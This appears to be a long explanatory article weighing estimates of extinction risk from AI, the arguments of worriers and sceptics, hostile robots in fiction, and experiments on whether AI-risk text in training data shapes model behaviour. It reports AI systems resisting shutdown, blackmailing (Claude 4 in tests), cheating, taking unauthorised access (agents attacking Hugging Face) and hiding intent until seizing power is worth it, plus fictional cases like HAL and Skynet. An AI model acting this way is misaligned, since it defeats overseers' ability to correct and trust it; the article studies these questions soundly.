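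Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics object to how the survey framed its question and complain that speculative disasters draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have made the method seem less robust than it is. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the share of respondents to the 2023 survey who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

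Questions about timing produced a far bigger discrepancy. In the latest survey, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation only by 2098. The two events are closely related, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers did not base their answers on a settled picture of the future.

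The surveys are good evidence that many people who build AI do not dismiss the danger, but much weaker evidence of its size, because knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone good at predicting wars, laws and the behaviour of companies. A researcher may also give a high figure without extinction being their chief worry. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

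### Forecasting panels

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the results of which appeared in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the risk at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe caused by AI that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent.

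The participants worked in teams for months, read each other's reasons and could earn rewards for persuasive ones, yet the superforecasters and experts ended almost as far apart as they had begun. They had started from different kinds of evidence. A superforecaster might begin with how rarely anything threatens a whole species and demand strong reasons to depart from that, while an expert might begin with what a very capable machine could do. No event during the tournament could show which starting point was better. In a later exercise, the institute brought worried and sceptical participants together for weeks of discussion, and again neither side moved much. They disagreed less about the next few years than about the more distant future, so the next model's release would not settle the argument.

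The superforecasters have better records than the experts, but they earned them on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event without precedent. The expert group is subject to selection bias, because people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

A newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute shows more clearly where the groups differ. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. Superforecasters therefore also expect AI to cause serious harm, but in the tournament they doubted that the harm would grow to the size of a global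 catastrophe.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end. If AI progressed slowly until 2030, the median expert put this chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it progressed so rapidly that machines could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the estimates were 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100. A forecaster's overall estimate would therefore depend heavily on how fast she expected AI to progress.

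Even a catastrophe of that size would leave billions of survivors. Other panels have counted much smaller harms as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025, who thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Catastrophic outcomes included losses above $100 billion, which is less than the roughly $160 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the result has almost no bearing on whether humanity will survive.

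### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports his estimate correctly in the main text, but the summary above it says "this decade", which would end the period about six years earlier.

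Other well-known researchers supported the warning, though they did not all make the same claim. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which does not imply extinction.

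Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in an interview series by Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 per cent, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. As reported, neither estimate came with a date. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

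Several of these people have seen AI systems that outsiders have not, so their alarm deserves attention. Their figures are harder to use, because they came without reasoning that others could check. Their agreement on 10 per cent may also be weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models also gave about 10 per cent, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating their training data, including published polls. Researchers read the same polls, and 10 per cent is a natural figure to choose for a danger that seems serious but unlikely.

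Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Developers grow neural networks through training instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot inspect what a network is planning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals a system learns in training to diverge from the intended ones once it becomes far more capable, and they see no reason for its abilities to stop at the human level. They also think engineers would get no second attempt, because a failure with the first machine powerful enough to defeat humanity would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

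Their claim is conditional, so it does not give a probability of extinction by any date. Someone who accepted it at 95 per cent, and saw a 30 per cent chance that a company would build such a machine by 2036, would put the chance of extinction from this cause at about 28 per cent. Someone who expected governments to prevent it could accept the whole argument and still give a low probability. The argument depends most on the claim that faults in training will become fatal as machines grow more capable. The experiments with trained agents show that such faults occur, but they cannot show with near-certainty how machines that do not exist would behave.

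### The sceptics and their critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology and move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a machine's abilities from its power, meaning what people let it control. They argue that a system that took orders as literally as the paperclip machine would fail at small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They think safety depends more on ordinary defences, such as monitoring, limited permissions and better-protected infrastructure, than on giving every machine the right goals.

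Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, and engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge from physics, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an accepted theory. This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including one close to zero, but governments still have to decide how much caution is justified.

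The argument that machines must earn trust before they receive power is incomplete. Carlsmith points out that a machine with long-term goals might behave well for years after people began using it, because seizing power was not yet worth the risk of being caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, though the poor isolation that let them out supports the claim that ordinary defences matter. The slow spread of AI would give people time to correct mistakes, but disempowerment could also be gradual.

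Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the extinction arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading laboratories recruit, CityNews reported. The L.A. Times adds the charge that the companies want regulation that would hinder new competitors. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon had already insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

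A company's self-interest is a fair reason to discount what it says about itself. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. But self-interest does not prove that the danger is unreal, and it is a weaker explanation for warnings from researchers who resign, since they give up their jobs at the companies their warnings are said to promote.

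The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Under the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not imply any particular goals, so he would need evidence that training creates this link. His stronger argument is that people could fight back with comparable machines that remained on their side. This would help as long as those machines did not share the same faults. Franzen worries more about people who use AI to harm others.

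Some of this disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. It cites two computer scientists as examples of the extremes: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Reading the safety literature might correct a false sense of security, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read it. The survey therefore cannot show whether the more worried experts are right.

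### Comparing the figures

| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment by power-seeking machines | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2023 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2023 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
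| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | Once someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certainty |

Estimates that cover different periods can disagree more than they appear to. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus, as of March 2026, gave a mean probability of 5 per cent to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points from AI. Hubinger's 10 per cent is about three times that AI figure, but if the AI risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would be about 0.4 per cent per decade, and Hubinger's figure would be roughly 25 times as high. The comparison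 is rough because the risk may well be concentrated in a few years around the arrival of very capable machines.

Estimates for different outcomes are also sometimes confused. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the philosopher Toby Ord as estimating about a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. Ord's figure in *The Precipice* was for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, including permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. If he gave those other outcomes any probability, his estimate for extinction alone must be lower.

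### Whether the events of 2026 changed the forecasts

No published forecast yet shows whether the events of 2026 changed expert opinion about existential risk. The AI Impacts survey came out two months after the attack on Hugging Face, but its data were by then more than 18 months old. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel closed a month before the attack. Christiano's warning and Hubinger's figure came afterwards, but individual statements made during a public argument cannot show whether opinion has changed across the field.

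The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October, after the incidents. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. No earlier round of the poll is available for comparison, and a "major risk to humanity" need not mean extinction.

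Public opinion appears to have shifted. Franzen reports that in a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people dated 9 September, 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. One journalist described the results as a year's change in attitudes within a week. However, the firm has faced criticism for leading questions in its AI polling, and people who think a threat is likely don't necessarily expect humanity to die out.

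Carlsmith's steps help explain why the incidents might raise some people's estimates of the risk and lower others'. The incidents make the third step more plausible, because companies built agents that pursued unintended goals and still wanted to use those agents. But they are also the sort of early warning that he hoped would prompt people to act, and OpenAI did pause some training. Someone who raised the third figure from 40 to 60 per cent and cut the fifth from 40 to 30 would change the total only from 5.1 to 5.8 per cent. The institute could better test how the incidents affected opinion by asking its panel the same questions again, but it planned to devote its next round to the benefits of AI.

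## How hostile robots in fiction compare with the analysis

Stories about dangerous machines are much older than computers. In the *Argonautica*, a Greek epic of the third century BC, a bronze giant called Talos patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes him as the first "killer robot". Talos does what his owners want, but modern writers more often imagine a machine that turns on its makers or carries out their wishes with terrible results.

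### Machines built to serve

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory sells artificial workers made from a substitute for living flesh. Governments also arm them as soldiers. A scientist at the factory alters some of them to be more like people, and they come to resent their owners. They revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The danger is revolt, because the robots act on their own wish to rule and not on anyone's orders. But they have killed everyone who knew how to make more robots, and the heroine has burned the only written instructions. They seem certain to die out until two of them fall in love in the last scene. Čapek had noticed that machines cannot safely kill a workforce they depend on, which is still a problem for extinction scenarios.

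Isaac Asimov disliked stories about robots revolting and gave his robots three laws, first set out in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In the story, a man on Mercury casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that could damage it. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the third law. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance, while the men who need the selenium run short of time. One of them breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, so that the first law overrides the other two. The danger in the story comes from a conflict between two laws that each look sensible alone.

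People have since come to see the laws as a serious proposal, although Asimov's plots depend on them going wrong. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the laws a storytelling device and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them.

His story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is closer to current worries. Four computers, called the Machines, manage the world economy, and small errors appear in their work. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines use them to make their political opponents lose jobs and influence, because they calculate that humanity would suffer if anyone damaged or removed the Machines. Like the coffee robot, they protect themselves because their goal requires it, and they have widened "no human" in the first law to "humanity". People are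 prosperous and at peace, but they no longer decide where civilisation is going. Calvin finds this wonderful, though another character finds it horrible, and Asimov doesn't settle their disagreement.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor who has lived through a terrible war builds robots to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The robots take their instructions literally. They forbid driving, sport and carpentry because people might get hurt, and they drug or operate on anyone who remains unhappy. The inventor tries and fails to destroy the computer that controls them, and they operate on his brain too. By the end, the main character has nothing to do but sit with his hands folded. The robots' goal is misspecified because it includes safety but omits freedom, and no one can correct it because the robots treat correction as a threat to the people they protect.

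HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault that the crew cannot find. Two astronauts privately discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues before the other shuts it down. In the novel and its sequel, Arthur C. Clarke explains that HAL was designed to report information accurately, but officials ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the two men. The danger starts with conflicting orders, as in "Runaround", but HAL can open airlocks and switch off life support. HAL's actions also fit the argument about instrumental behaviour, since it believes that the mission needs it and that it could not take part if disconnected.

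### Machines built to defend

Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) takes place late in a war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations. The UN side has released "claws", small bladed machines that hunt soldiers, and has left underground factories to repair and redesign them without human help. UN troops wear badges that keep the claws away. The factories begin making models that look like people, including a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, so that soldiers will let them into bunkers. Self-modification makes the machines dangerous to both sides, because the new models still aim to kill soldiers but ignore the badges. At the end, a human-looking model sets off for the UN's base on the Moon, and the hero realises that the different models have started making weapons to use against each other.

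In *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defences. Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, not only the enemy as its makers intended, and starts a nuclear war. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that it acted after its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. Skynet can be read as a defence system doing its job with too broad a definition of "threat", though audiences usually see its actions as a revolt. The war leaves survivors, as RAND expects a real nuclear war would, so the outcome is less extreme than in many warnings about AI.

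### Machines built to pursue

Skynet sends the Terminator, a robot covered in human flesh, back in time to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the leader of the human resistance. The Terminator is dangerous because it does exactly its job and has no rule for giving up, not because it hates her. It also has too little information about its target, so it looks up her name in the telephone book and kills two other women called Sarah Connor before it finds the right one. The earlier arithmetic about false alarms applies here because two of the three people who matched the name were bystanders.

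"Metalhead" (2017), an episode of *Black Mirror*, has a more plausible machine. Three people break into a warehouse to find a teddy bear for a dying child. A four-legged guard robot kills two of them, fires tracking devices into the third, Bella, and follows her for miles. When she climbs a tree, it waits below and switches to low power, so she throws sweets at it through the night to wake it and drain its battery. At sunrise it recharges and resumes the chase. She destroys it, but its last action is to fire more trackers into her, and other robots set off towards her.

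The dog does not appear to have malfunctioned. It is guarding a warehouse, and whoever gave it that job set no limits on how far it could go, how long it could chase anyone or how much force a theft could justify. The episode never shows an owner who could call it off. A real guard robot could be dangerous in this way without being more intelligent than today's machines, though it would need a much better body and power supply.

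### Where the usual story misleads

These works differ a great deal, but the popular idea of a robot uprising comes mostly from *R.U.R.* and the *Terminator* films.

| | The common uprising story | The analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred, resentment or a wish to rule | Any goal that gives people too little weight |
| Body | An army of humanoid robots | Software that acts through networks, equipment and people, with robots essential only for replacing human labour |
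| Speed | A sudden revolt, then a war lasting years | Possibly faster than people can respond, or so gradual that nobody notices a revolt |
| Human chances | Poor at first, until heroes find a weakness | Good while machines depend on people, poor once people have lost control |
| Ending | Victory, or a new start for the survivors | Recovery, extinction or permanent disempowerment, perhaps in comfort |

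Malice is the most misleading trait of hostile robots in fiction. A person who expects a dangerous machine to be angry may trust one that is polite, as Williamson's robots always are. That person may also dismiss the whole subject after learning that software has no feelings.

Fictional armies of humanoid robots make people look for danger in the wrong place. They also obscure the fact that an army needs suppliers. *The Terminator* mentions automated factories, but not who ran the mines and power stations that supplied them after a nuclear war. The objection that AI has no body is therefore strong against that story.

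Stories about hostile robots feature a long war that people can win largely because it makes a good plot. Bostrom has pointed out that films seldom show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because that would not be much fun to watch. The stories therefore leave out catastrophes that happen too quickly to resist, as well as any loss of control that would be dull on film. "The Evitable Conflict" does depict an undramatic loss of control, by presenting it as a detective story about faulty production figures.

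Williamson and Asimov anticipated the analysis best, probably because both began with a machine that works and asked what its instructions would lead to. Their stories show that people worried about literal-minded machines decades before anyone could train one, so the worry did not originate with today's AI companies. The stories don't show that the outcomes they describe are likely.

### What scholars have found in the stories

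In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work and fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires and fear that people will no longer need each other. Finally, they hope to use machines to dominate others and fear that the machines will rise up. In each pair, the same machine can bring about the hope or the fear, depending on whether people stay in control of it.

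An uprising is only one of the four fears, but it dominates public debate. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the fear of becoming redundant, which most people associate with losing a job rather than a threat to humanity.

The stories also vary between countries. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction, such as the Terminator, with Japanese stories that more often show a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. The review, by Britain's Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, drew on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018. It recommended more varied portrayals, partly to secure public confidence in the technology, but that confidence is only desirable if the technology deserves it. The contrast with Japan suggests that a society's fear of robots depends partly on its stories, so how strongly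 people fear robots is a poor measure of the danger.

### Whether a story can count as evidence

Yudkowsky warns of extinction, but he also wrote the best-known argument against using films to support such warnings. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* begins with people who hear about advanced AI and immediately mention *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They don't believe the films are true, but they treat them like historical cases, asking whether building a clever machine "led to" nuclear war.

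Yudkowsky's main objection is that a novelist has to settle every detail, such as whether a door is locked, while a forecaster can give a probability. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot contains ten independent details, each as likely as not, the chance that all ten come true is 1 in 1,024. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one plot out of many without evidence for choosing it. The question also draws attention to who would win a war between humans and machines, and away from how the machines' goals came about. Yudkowsky admits that he once treated fiction as evidence himself, when he defended a claim about brain implants by explaining why a character in a novel had performed badly, before remembering that the character wasn't real.

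His argument can be used against people who warn of extinction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade gives a short version of it when he dismisses their case as "sci-fi". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics in the AI safety community have no standard argument or single text to respond to. They were defending their own company, Mechanize, which those critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. A reader commenting on a copy of the essay objected that the three would accept only empirical evidence, which nobody could have for an event that has never happened.

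The charge is partly fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares included an invented account of an AI destroying humanity in their 2025 book. By Yudkowsky's own standard, that account can illustrate their argument but doesn't make it more probable. Writers on the subject are in an awkward position because critics ask for specific scenarios and then find that each one resembles a film.

A claim can resemble a film and still be true. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, though he also wrote about an invasion from Mars. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, then learns that it resembles a well-known story. If 60 per cent of real dangers and 60 per cent of imaginary ones resemble such a story, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. A small discount may be justified, because exciting but baseless ideas get repeated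 more often than dull ones. If the figure were 80 per cent for imaginary dangers and still 60 per cent for real ones, the estimate would fall to 7.7 per cent. This discount applies only to someone who knows nothing else about the claim, and anyone who has examined the steps of the argument should judge the claim by those instead.

### *Slaughterbots* and fiction as advocacy

Some fiction is meant to persuade. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with Stuart Russell. In the film, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists in separate parts and asks for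 a ban. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* work perfectly and obey whoever launches them, so the film is about deliberate misuse and has little to do with loss of control. It depicts mass casualties, well short of an existential catastrophe.

The weapons analyst Paul Scharre objected that governments were not mass-producing such drones to kill civilians, that defences against small drones were available, and that terrorists would struggle to organise attacks on that scale. Russell and three colleagues published a reply. Since then, the war in Ukraine has made Scharre's doubts about mass production less convincing, while his point about defences has held up better. The film combines a technical claim, that engineers could build the drone, with a strategic one, that nobody could stop a swarm of them. A writer would have to support each claim,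 but on screen both look equally real. People can also mistake a spoken story for fact, as news organisations did when they reported the US Air Force's hypothetical drone scenario as a simulation that had actually been run.

### Whether stories about hostile AI make models behave worse

The text that language models learn from includes science fiction and articles about AI risk. If a model learns from them that an AI facing shutdown usually fights back, it might do the same when someone asks it to play that AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

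Anthropic has said that the original source of Claude 4's attempt at blackmail, described earlier, was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human characters such as HAL, which removed about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. In one version's documents the AIs misbehaved, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174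 scenarios with a choice between a good and a harmful action. They had written documents to match about two-thirds of the scenarios and kept the rest, which came from a textbook, as a check.

| Text used in training | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
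| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent took the model from slightly better than guessing to no better. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. After the further training that companies use to make models safe and helpful, the version with the bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away.

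The experiment is weak evidence about fiction in particular, because the filter removed news, research and ordinary conversation about AI along with the stories. When Tice and colleagues added only positive fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, it worked much less well than the short documents about specific dilemmas. They also could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points. Moreover, choosing between two answers is very different from running a company's computers.

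OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through maths and coding problems, without any safety training. On the questions from the original experiment, they ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the researchers found no significant overall difference. They suspect that training on any sort of material about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more noticeable to a model. They also caution that they tried only one collection of documents,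 which may have been too small, and that some models may have recognised the tests.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude misbehaved more in a test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it had dropped the character that safety training had given it. Training models on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, together with invented stories about AIs with good values, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas was more efficient. In a separate set of experiments, a much smaller collection of these conversations cut the rate across three tests from 22 to about 1 per cent.

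Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they never tested this by training a model without science fiction. Their results show that good stories can help, which does not prove that bad stories caused the problem. In their technical account, they also put more of the blame on the company than its public statement did. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, so it had little guidance on how to behave as an agent with access to email.

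The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters far more than anything a model has read. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude became more likely to cheat after training on fake documents describing it as a habitual cheat. Almost any later training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The project has a stake in this conclusion because it publishes frightening scenarios about AI, and Tice and colleagues used one of them, *AI 2027*, as a source of test questions. Still, OpenAI's results support its position.

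Ed Finn is more worried. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) compares developers to parents who tell their toddlers about little except people's bad decisions. The comparison fits a model that has only read text, but not one that has also had months of training to correct its behavior. The danger remains in situations that this training never covered, where Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it has read.

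None of this gives novelists a good reason to stop writing about hostile machines. One more story is a tiny fraction of a model's training text, which the developer chooses. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of well-behaved AIs worked better than removing the alarming material, and it left the warnings available for people to read.
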